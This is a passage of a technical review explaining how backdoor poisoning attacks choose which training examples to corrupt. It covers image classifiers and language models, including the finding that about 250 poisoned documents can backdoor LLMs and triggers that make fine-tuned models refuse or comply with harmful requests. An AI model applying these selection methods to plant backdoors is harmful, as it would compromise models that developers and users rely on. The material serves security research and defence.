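# How attackers choose which training examples to poison: difficulty, contrastive and influence criteria in backdoor attacks

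## Backdoor poisoning and the choice of examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present in the input. The trigger may be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a prompt or some condition that the input meets. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the flaw. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means corrupting a small number of training examples so that the model learns to connect the trigger with a target, the label or behaviour the attackers want. The risk exists because developers train on web text, public datasets and contractors' work that nobody has checked line by line.

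Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained detectors of US traffic signs on data in which some stop signs carried a small sticker and a false label. The models misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but their average accuracy on ordinary images stayed within three percentage points of the clean model's 90%.

Language models can acquire the same kind of flaw. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts an existing model. The attacker adds a handful of examples to the training data, each pairing a request that contains a chosen phrase with a refusal. The fine-tuned model then refuses any request containing that phrase, however harmless, and answers everything else as before.

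*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) divides backdoor attacks into three steps. The attacker selects examples from a clean dataset, alters them by adding a trigger and often changing the label, and returns them to the training data. Most research focused on the alteration, for instance on designing triggers that people cannot see. Selection got little attention until *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) treated it as a separate optimisation problem.

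The candidate pool is the set of examples the attacker could corrupt, and the poison set is the subset the attacker chooses to corrupt. The poison budget is the number of examples the attacker may corrupt, and the poisoning rate is that number as a share of the training data. The victim model is the model that someone else trains on the poisoned data.

Clean accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the target. For classifiers, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

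$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, and $y$ is the true label of $x$. The condition after the bar leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Without it, a harmless classifier with ten equally common classes would score about 10%. With language models someone has to decide what counts as producing the target; Muhamed and colleagues look for the target text in the response. Stealth, meaning how hard the poisoning is to notice or remove, has no single measure. Unchanged clean accuracy is one kind of stealth, and a poisoned example that passes human inspection is another.

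### What the attacker can change and know

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as in the stop-sign case. In a clean-label attack, the attacker knows the labels but leaves them unchanged, and so typically adds the trigger to examples that already belong to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats these as the two main families in image work. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) added the no-label attack, in which the attacker has no labels and can alter only the inputs. In fine-tuning data for a language model, the response serves as the label, so the refusal attack is a dirty-label attack.

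An attacker might leave labels unchanged because false ones make poisoned images easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, most of them visibly mislabelled. They then inspected the images whose labels least matched the classifier's predictions. About 20 of the first 300 were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

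Each restriction on labels narrows the attacker's choice of examples. With dirty labels, the attacker can poison any example in the dataset, because they also change its label. With clean labels, they can usually poison only examples from the target class. Without labels, they cannot tell which examples share a class, and if the trigger is spread over many classes, the model does not learn to associate it with any one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore call choosing the poison set the key challenge of their setting. Because the attacker in this setting also cannot choose a target class in advance, Wang and colleagues compute the ASR for whichever class most triggered inputs are assigned to.

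Attackers also differ in what they know, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. To choose examples, an attacker must at least be able to see the data. Many methods also need a surrogate model to compute scores in place of the victim model, and some need repeated training runs to test trial poison sets.

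The term "white-box" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Xia and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the victim's architecture, optimiser and training settings. Muhamed and colleagues use it for an attacker with access to the model's parameters, gradients and internal activations, in contrast to an "oracle-only" attacker, who can have a model trained on a poison set but learns only how well the attack worked. Turner and colleagues assume full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, arguing that most developers use standard ones, and test a weaker attacker separately.

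Gu and colleagues' attacker trained the model and could change anything about the process, including the model's weights, so had little need to choose examples carefully. Selection matters more in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023), which assumes the attacker can change only the dataset.

### The selection problem

Write $P$ for the candidate pool, $k$ for the poison budget and $S$ for a poison set. Let $\mathrm{ASR}(S)$ be the attack success rate of a model trained on the clean data together with $S$. With the trigger and the target fixed, Muhamed and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

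$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq P,\ |S| = k}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{ASR}(S)$$

The attacker's goal is to find the set of $k$ examples in the pool that produces the strongest backdoor. An earlier formulation of this problem by Xia and colleagues also required clean accuracy to stay above a chosen threshold. If the poisoned examples ruined the model's ordinary performance, the victim would discard it.

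No formula gives $\mathrm{ASR}(S)$ from $S$. Someone has to train a model on the set and test it, and the number of sets is enormous. A pool of 900 candidates and a budget of 9 give

$$\binom{900}{9} \approx 10^{21}$$

possible poison sets. At one minute per training run, the time Muhamed and colleagues report for a very small language model, measuring them all would take about two quadrillion years. A practical attacker may manage a few hundred runs.

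A single measurement of attack success rate (ASR) can be unreliable. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports ASRs from 23% to 99.7% across four fine-tuning runs of a model with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds. The poisoning budget was close to the minimum at which the attack worked at all. The choice of examples ought to matter most near that minimum, since almost any set will work far above it.

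Most attackers in the literature choose which examples to poison at random. Gu and colleagues picked their images this way, Turner and colleagues describe random selection as part of the standard attack, and Muhamed and colleagues found that it was still the usual practice in 2026. Random selection is therefore the baseline for judging other criteria. A fair comparison should account for computing time, because an attacker with time to spare could draw many random sets, test each and keep the best. Xia and colleagues therefore ran random selection 30 times for every 3 runs of their own method, which took about the same computing time, and compared the best results of each.

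### How many examples an attack needs

An attacker could poison every available example instead of choosing among them. Li and colleagues point out that a larger poison set makes the backdoor more likely to work but also more likely to be discovered. Heavy poisoning can damage the model as well. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, errors on clean images rose as the share of backdoored images grew.

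Language models are trained on so much text that poisoning even a small share of it takes many documents. Studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

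Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models saw proportionally more clean data. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

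The backdoor in these runs was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the attack still worked when the poisoning rate was more than twenty times lower.

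Fine-tuning produced the same result. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one easy behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not extend to larger models or more complex behaviours. Later experiments found higher thresholds. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tunings to teach an agent, a model that acts through software tools, a hidden action. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750.

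In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder task: making an agent carry out a harmful action by poisoning only the pretraining data, with no knowledge of how the victim would train the model. In one test, 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens produced the action on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus raised that to 20%. Because the corpus stayed the same size, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. It does show that a few hundred documents are not enough to implant every behaviour.

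When an attack needs only a few poisoned examples, the choice of examples becomes more interesting, though perhaps less than it seems. Anthropic argues that attackers were held back mainly by the difficulty of getting material into the training data at all, not by the exact number of examples they needed. An attacker who can reach only a few pages also has few examples to choose from.

Souly and colleagues varied how many examples they poisoned but did not compare ways of choosing them. They made each poisoned document by taking the opening of a training document, cut at a random length, and adding the trigger followed by random text. Their figure of 250 documents therefore applies to poison that was not selected for strength. A selected set might need fewer documents or have a stronger effect with the same number. Muhamed and colleagues give reason to suspect this, since the ASR in their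 fine-tuning experiments ranged from 3% to 80% when only the poison set varied.

### Ranking by score and its three premises

Searching $10^{21}$ sets is infeasible, so many methods rank the candidates instead. They compute a pointwise score for each example separately, which means 900 scores for a pool of 900, and select the $k$ examples with the highest scores. Some scores measure how hard an example is to learn. Others estimate its influence, which is the change in the model's loss (its error on chosen test inputs) when that one training example gets more weight. Set-level selection instead chooses the poison set as a whole and accounts for how its examples interact.

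Whether ranking is sound depends on how the strength of a set relates to its members. Muhamed and colleagues write this relation as a sum, which for the ASR reads

$$\mathrm{ASR}(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{i<j;\ i,j \in S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the contribution of example $i$ on its own, and $b_{ij}$ is the additional effect, positive or negative, of including both $i$ and $j$. The dots stand for interactions among three or more examples. If all the $a_i$ were equal and all interactions were zero, random selection would work as well as any other method. Ranking examples by score relies on three assumptions.

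1. The score measures each example's effect. It has to put the candidates in the order that the $a_i$ would. A plausible stand-in may fail at this: an image can be hard to learn because it is blurred, and blur alone does not make it good at teaching the trigger. Muhamed and colleagues call the error "precision loss".
2. Effects add up, so that the interaction terms are small enough to ignore. Suppose two near-identical examples each raise the ASR by 10 points alone. Together they may raise it by 11, because the second teaches the model almost nothing new. In the extreme case the ranking fills the whole poison set with copies of one strong example. Interactions can also help the attacker, when two examples that look weak alone work well together. Muhamed and colleagues call the error from ignoring all this "additivity loss", and a more accurate score for each example cannot remove it.
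3. The surrogate resembles the victim. Attackers compute scores on a model they can train or inspect, while the backdoor has to work in a model that someone else trains. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) warns that selection based on a trial attack can do worse when the trial's settings differ from the victim's. The attack itself may matter as well: according to *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, examples that succeed in one attack may not be effective in another.

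A method can satisfy one premise and fail another, and the experiments in the following sections test each of them.

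## Difficulty scores: examples the model keeps forgetting

The earliest criterion for ranking candidates was how hard each one is to learn, and it came from research on ordinary training. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) followed individual examples through training and called each change from a correct to an incorrect classification a forgetting event. For example, if a model labels a picture of a cat as cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, cat over six epochs (passes through the training data), the picture has two forgetting events, in the third and fifth epochs.

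Much of Toneva and colleagues' evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Almost a third of the images (31.3%) had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. These were obvious cases, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the images with the most events looked unusual or ambiguous. When they removed 30% of the training set, starting with the least forgotten images, accuracy barely changed, whereas removing images at random lowered it quickly. They compare the often-forgotten images to support vectors, the few data points near the boundary between two classes that determine its position.

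The ranking was less reliable for the most forgotten images. When Toneva and colleagues removed one block of 5,000 images at a time, removing blocks with more forgetting events generally hurt accuracy more, but some of the most forgotten images seemed to make the model worse. Wrong labels may explain this. In a separate test, they randomly changed the labels of 20% of the images, and those images were forgotten the most.

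### The filtering-and-updating strategy

Xia and colleagues applied the same count to poisoned images. Here a forgetting event occurs when the model classifies a poisoned image as the target class in one epoch and as another class in the next. In a trial attack on CIFAR-10 with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones, 66.1% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one and 16.9% had two or more. From Toneva and colleagues' results, we would expect the model to forget nearly all of these images, because every poisoned image in a dirty-label attack is mislabelled. It probably forgets fewer because the trigger gives it an easy way to predict the target label.

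Next, Xia and colleagues removed poisoned images in order, least forgotten first, and retrained. Removing the first 40% hardly affected the ASR. The ASR began to fall between 40% and 60%, and it fell fast beyond 60%, once the removals reached images with forgetting events. They conclude that forgettable images contribute most to the attack. However, the images removed between 40% and 60% had a forgetting score of zero, the same as those removed earlier, so removing such images mattered little until they became scarce. A fixed score for each image cannot capture this effect, because it depends on how many similar images remain.

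Xia and colleagues found that an attacker who wants the images with the most forgetting events gains little by poisoning more images in a single trial run. When they raised the number of poisoned images from one for every 20 clean ones to one for every two, the model learned the trigger so easily that the number of images with two or more events stayed about the same. The extra poison only added images with low counts. Trials therefore have to stay small, and the attacker needs several of them to cover the pool, as in the group's filtering-and-updating strategy (FUS).

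1. Draw a random poison set as large as the budget allows.
2. Train a model from scratch on the clean data plus this set, counting the forgetting events of each poisoned image.
3. Drop a fixed share of the set, starting with the images that have the fewest events.
4. Refill the set with random candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and use the set that results.

In the main experiments the share was one half and the number of rounds was 10, with 60 epochs of training in each.

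As an invented example, take a budget of six images, A to F. After one training run the counts are:

| Image | Forgetting events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | dropped |
| B | 3 | kept |
| C | 0 | dropped |
| D | 1 | kept |
| E | 0 | dropped |
| F | 2 | kept |

The attacker draws three new candidates, G, H and J, and adds them to B, D and F for the next round. The attacker then trains a new model on this set, with all six counts reset to zero. B might now have only one forgetting event and drop out, because the count depends partly on which other images are in the set and partly on chance.

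The procedure ends with a refill, so if the attacker stopped after this one round, G, H and J would go into the attack unscored. When each round replaces half of the set, half of the final poison set is always chosen at random. Replacing less in each round reduces that fraction, but the search then reaches fewer candidates. With one poisoned image per 100 clean ones, Xia and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.3% when they replaced 30% of the set each round and 92.1% when they replaced half. Replacing the whole set, which amounts to random selection, gave 87.6%.

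### How much FUS saved

The main tests used a trigger that blends a second picture faintly into the whole image. When the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture and training settings, FUS raised the ASR over random selection by about 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 4 to 5 points on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. To reach the same ASR, FUS needed 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection on CIFAR-10, and 68% to 74% as many on ImageNet-10.

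These percentages compare the best runs of each method, so they do not show what a typical run achieves. They also rely on interpolation between the poisoning rates that Xia and colleagues tested. At high rates the ASR is already close to its ceiling and rises slowly with each extra poisoned image, so the same result can be described as a two-point gain in ASR or as a halving of the number of poisoned images needed.

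FUS also needed 9% to 59% fewer poisoned examples than random selection when the victim used a different architecture, optimiser or batch size. Later work found that some mismatches between the surrogate and the victim remove this advantage.

### Adding a curvature filter

Ten or more full training runs are a lot of work to choose a few hundred images. To shorten the search, Li and colleagues looked for a cheaper score that could discard poor candidates first. They chose the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. For an image $x$ and a trigger pattern $k$, their score is

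$$\gamma(x) = \left\lVert \nabla_x L(x+k) - \nabla_x L(x) \right\rVert$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels. A low value means that adding the trigger leaves this gradient almost unchanged. Once a single model has been trained, computing the score takes two backward passes per image.

The images that FUS selected tended to have low curvature, which suggested that an attacker could skip FUS and pick the lowest-curvature images directly. When Li and colleagues tried this with 500 images, the attack did worse than one using 500 random images. The 500 images with the highest curvature did worse still. But 500 images drawn at random from the 5,000 with the lowest curvature beat both random selection and FUS. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result of the lowest 500 to a lack of diversity. If they are right, curvature is useful for ruling images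 out, but choosing strictly by lowest curvature fails because the effects of similar images are not additive.

FUS++, an improved version of FUS, trains one model on a random poison set, computes the curvature of every candidate and keeps those with the lowest curvature, ten times as many as the poisoning budget. It then runs FUS within this smaller pool. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images (1% of the number of clean images), FUS++ reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.923 across 16 combinations of architecture and training settings, compared with 0.871 for random selection. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both.

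Plain FUS also averaged 0.923 when it replaced fewer images in each successive round. The curvature filter's advantage was speed, since FUS needed 15 rounds and FUS++ needed only two, including one to compute curvature. Running FUS++ for more rounds lowered its ASR slightly, which is odd if forgetting counts keep bringing better images into the set.

Outside image classification, the gains were mostly small. FUS++ beat random selection by about one point in classifying news articles and about three points in classifying sound recordings.

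### Classes, images and triggers

Li and colleagues also investigated why the images FUS selects are effective. Classes that resemble the target are overrepresented in the selected sets. When the target was "truck", cars made up 18.8% of the selected images, against about 10% in a random draw. If this resemblance fully explained why the selected images are effective, an attacker could poison more car images without computing any scores.

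To test this, they drew random images in the same class proportions as the FUS sets. For the truck target, this gave an ASR of 83.7%, no better than the 84.0% of an ordinary random draw and well below the 90.8% of the FUS set. The other nine targets gave similar results. They concluded that the class distribution is a side effect of what makes the FUS sets effective, not the cause.

Li and colleagues conclude that the efficiency of a poison set comes from the pairing of image and trigger, not from the image alone. They chose poison sets using one trigger and then attacked with another. Images chosen using a cartoon picture as the trigger also worked well with other triggers, but images chosen using a picture of a coloured tube did not. An attacker who changes the trigger may therefore have to score the candidates again.

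### Distance from the target

Forgetting counts are whole numbers and most of them are zero, so many candidates tie. They also take a complete training run to collect. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a finer measure that is available after a few epochs. The representation-distance score of a poisoned image $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{RD}(x') = \left\lVert f(x';\theta) - y' \right\rVert_2$$

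where $f(x';\theta)$ is the list of probabilities that the surrogate assigns to the classes and $y'$ is the list that would be perfect for the attacker, with 1 for the target and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose there are three classes and the target is the third. If the surrogate gives a poisoned image probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its distance from (0, 0, 1) is about 1.16. An image with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a distance of about 0.24. The attacker prefers the first image because its prediction is farther from the target.

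The justification is that an example changes a model through its gradient, so one with a larger gradient should change it more. For the usual classification loss, the gradient is the difference between the predicted and desired probabilities, multiplied by the derivative of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The full gradient is slow to compute for every candidate, so Wu and colleagues keep only the difference and use its length as the score. They use this score in the same cycle of dropping and refilling as FUS.

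On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, computing representation distance took 60 epochs of training (10 rounds of 6), while forgetting counts took 300. The two scores performed about equally well at the higher poisoning rates, and representation distance did better at the lowest ones. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests at the lowest rate, selecting examples by representation distance gave an average attack success rate of 94%, compared with 86% for random selection.

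The score depends heavily on when the attacker computes it, because an image's difficulty changes as the model trains. If the surrogate trained for more than about 15 epochs before scoring, the selected set did worse than a random one. Wu and colleagues explain that by then the model has already fitted the influential images, so they score low. Forgetting counts, by contrast, are almost useless early in training, when few images have had time to be learned and forgotten.

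### A game between the selection and the model

FUS only ever scores the images in its current set. Zhu and colleagues, in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, wanted to compare the whole dataset in every round. They give each of the $n$ training images a number $m_i$, which is 1 if the attacker poisons the image and 0 otherwise. The full list of these numbers, $m$, is the poisoning mask. They then set up a min-max problem, a game between two players with opposite aims:

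$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{m}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-m_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+m_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $T$ adds the trigger. One player adjusts the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ to lower the total loss, which is ordinary training on poisoned data. The other adjusts the mask to raise it, by poisoning the images that are currently hardest for the surrogate.

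The second player's best move is easy to compute. Changing $m_i$ from 0 to 1 replaces the image's clean loss with its poisoned loss, so the total rises in proportion to

$$s_i = \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),y_{\text{target}}\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

The attacker ranks the images by $s_i$ and poisons those at the top, excluding the target class and taking the same proportion of images from every other class. The attacker then trains the surrogate for one epoch on the new selection and ranks the images again. Fifteen rounds take 15 epochs, compared with 600 for FUS in the same tests.

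When the surrogate was a smaller version of the victim's architecture, the learned mask usually beat both FUS and random selection. On CIFAR-10 with the blended trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.216%, or 12 images per class, the attack success rate (ASR) was 64.6% for the learned mask, 51.1% for FUS and 50.7% for random selection. At the lowest rate, three images per class, the ASR with a small patch as the trigger was below 1% for all three selection methods.

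Part of the method's success comes from set-level selection, because the equal-shares constraint forces the poison set to be varied, regardless of how hard each image is. When Zhu and colleagues stopped excluding the target class, the ASR of the patch attack fell from 80.6% to 75.3%. When they also removed the equal shares, it fell to 71.5%, still above the 68.0% of FUS.

FUS did surprisingly badly in these experiments. Random selection had a higher average ASR than FUS in 15 of the 35 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues replaced the original images with poisoned copies, whereas Xia and colleagues, in the original tests, added the copies and kept the images. When both are present, the model trains on the same picture under two labels, with the trigger as the only difference, which may help it learn the trigger.

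### Why hard examples might help

A model can fit a poisoned image by relying on the trigger, which all the poisoned images share, or on something in the image's own content. If the target label is "truck", the wheels and bodywork in a poisoned picture of a car already suggest that label, so the model can get it right while learning little about the trigger. In a poisoned picture of a frog, only the trigger suggests "truck", so the model has to rely on it. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the same reasoning for attacks that leave labels unchanged. Zhu and colleagues add that a backdoor strong enough to work on hard images should also generalise to easier ones after training.

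This is a plausible account of how difficulty could help, but an image can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the trigger, such as blur. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, dividing the training signal from a poisoned example into a part due to the trigger and a part due to the example's own content or difficulty. Forgetting counts and representation distance measure the two together, so a high score may come entirely from the example's content or difficulty.

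Which images count as hard also depends on the score. By the argument about cars and frogs, an attacker whose target is "truck" should avoid cars, yet FUS selected more cars than any other class. The learned mask's score $s_i$ subtracts the clean loss, so it favours images that the model recognises easily when they are clean. Suppose two poisoned images both have a loss of 3.0, but one is an obvious ship with a clean loss of 0.1 and the other is a murky one with a clean loss of 1.5. Their scores are 2.9 and 1.5, so the attacker picks the obvious ship.

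Zhu and colleagues confirmed this preference in the images their learned mask chose, which had distinctive features and were easy to remember. These images also had few forgetting events while the victim trained on the poisoned data, yet they made the stronger attack. If frequent forgetting made images effective, this set should have been weak. I don't think this refutes FUS, since its sets did beat random ones in several studies, but it suggests that forgetting sometimes accompanies a strong effect without measuring it.

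Lee and colleagues tried to separate the trigger's effect from the example's own difficulty. They score a candidate by how much the surrogate's support for the target changes when they neutralise the trigger and leave the rest of the example unchanged. They tested this on models that judge whether computer code contains a security flaw, using an attack that makes flawed code pass as safe. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their score produced the highest ASR for all five kinds of trigger. For one of them, the ASR was 70.7%, compared with about 60.6% for random selection and 56.7% for an unpoisoned model. The score came first in only nine of the fifteen settings overall, so removing the example's own difficulty from the score helps most at the lowest poisoning rate.

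In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods under identical conditions. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisoned images and a small patch trigger. Each ASR is the average of five runs, and the selection times are averages that also include runs with a blended trigger.

| Method | ASR | Selection time |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 81.2% | under 1 second |
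| FUS | 86.1% | 3,542 seconds |
| Representation distance | 91.1% | 354 seconds |
| Coverage of the candidate pool | 98.3% | 21 seconds |

Yang and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and attack, and both difficulty scores beat random selection on average in all of them. For FUS, the margin was sometimes about one point or less, well within the variation between runs. The method that did best in all six sorts the candidates into groups of similar images and poisons the most central image in each group, without measuring difficulty.

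## Hard examples when labels stay unchanged

The argument for poisoning hard examples is strongest in clean-label attacks, where the poisoned image already fits its label and the model can often classify it correctly without the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, almost every poisoned image contradicts its label, so training pushes the model to learn the trigger whichever images the attacker picks.

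Turner and colleagues measured how much keeping labels unchanged weakens the attack. On CIFAR-10, the dirty-label attack from *BadNets* was very effective with about 75 poisoned images. When they ran the same attack using only images from the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible targets, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of that class.

*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) calls this competition between the trigger and an image's real content "antagonistic effects". *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in models that classify networks of connected points, where the ordinary structure of the target class overshadows the trigger.

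Keeping the labels also limits the attacker to images from the target class, which in CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images instead of 50,000. The useful ones are those whose ordinary features predict the label poorly, such as a truck that looks like a ship in the photo.

Turner and colleagues made such images instead of searching for them. They slightly altered target-class images so that a separately trained model would tend to misclassify them, then added the trigger. With 75 altered images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. During training, the victim model's loss on these images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model was relying on the trigger, as expected from the argument.

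Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify by adding random noise before the trigger. A little noise usually strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. They suggest that a model learns only a weak link between trigger and target from an image with no clear features, because nothing in the image conflicts with the trigger. The link would then be too weak to override the clear features of another class in ordinary test images. If they are right, a truck that resembles a ship makes better poison than a blurred truck, even when the two are equally hard for a model to classify.

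### Loss, gradient norm and forgetting

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, proposed choosing target-class images by one of three measures of hardness. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and scores each image $x$ with its correct label $y$:

- Loss is $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$, the surrogate's error on the image. With the usual classification loss, an image that the surrogate assigns to its correct class with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.
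- Gradient norm is $\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \rVert$, the size of the change that the image calls for in the surrogate's parameters $\theta$.
- Forgetting events are the same count as before, but on clean images.

These calculations don't involve the trigger, so the attacker can train one surrogate and use its ranking with any trigger. But FUS needs a series of trial attacks with the trigger in place.

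*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) had already used gradient norm to choose which images to poison. The attacker makes small changes to target-class images, without adding the trigger, so that training on them pushes the model in the same direction as training on triggered images would. Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients, reasoning that these would push harder. They found that selection noticeably improved the attack. With 500 poisoned images, the full attack reached an ASR of 85% on CIFAR-10, but that figure also reflects repeated retraining of the surrogate, so it does not show how much selection contributed.

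*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* compares all three measures with random selection. The ASRs below are for CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class.

| Selection | Small patch | Blended picture | Reduced range of blue shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% |
| Loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% |
| Gradient norm | 52.6% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
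| Forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% |

Loss and gradient norm give similar results for the first two triggers, which makes sense because both grow with the error in the surrogate's prediction. Selecting by forgetting events works much better, possibly because a fully trained surrogate fits nearly all of its training images, so their final losses are a poor measure of how hard they were to learn, while forgetting events are counted throughout training.

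Small differences in this table mean little, because random selection with the patch had an ASR of 20.5%, not 37.2%, in another comparison from the same study at the same poisoning rate. Forgetting events beat loss by 12 to 46 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. They also beat loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each. With 100 poisoned images and the patch, the ASR was 59.4% for forgetting events, 17.8% for loss and 7.5% for random selection. With 250 poisoned images, the gap between forgetting events and loss shrank from 42 points to 9, as an attacker who poisons half of the class has less choice about which images to use.

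A forgetting count ignores which wrong class the surrogate chose. The study therefore gives less weight to common confusions. Let $N_c(x)$ be the number of times that the surrogate switched from the correct label to class $c$ for image $x$, and $N_c$ the total for all target-class images. One version of the score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{c} w_c\, N_c(x), \qquad w_c = 1 - \frac{\log(1+N_c)}{\sum_{c'} \log(1+N_{c'})}$$

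If the target is "cat" and the surrogate misclassifies cats only as dogs (999 times) and trucks (9 times), the weights are 0.25 for dogs and 0.75 for trucks, so one confusion with a truck counts as much as three with a dog. This version raised the ASR of the patch attack from 71.7% to 82.1%. A version that penalised common confusions much more steeply had an ASR of 53.9% with the blue-shade trigger, worse than plain forgetting counts.

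### An attacker who holds only one class

All these scores need a surrogate that can distinguish the target class from the others, so the attacker must have the whole dataset. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who supplies the data for a single class. For example, a developer building a plant classifier might get images of each species from a supplier in a different region. The attacker sees only their own images and knows nothing about the victim model or the other classes.

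Nguyen and colleagues first checked that hardness matters when the attacker has full information. They ranked the target-class examples by the distance between a surrogate model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. This is the same formula as representation distance, but applied to clean images and true labels. The attack success rate (ASR) rose as they poisoned sets of harder examples.

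Their first method for the restricted attacker uses a pretrained network, one that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. The network turns each image $x_i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$ that describes its features. The distance between two images and the score of an image are

$$d(x_i,x_j) = 1 - \frac{z_i^{\top} z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, x_j)$$

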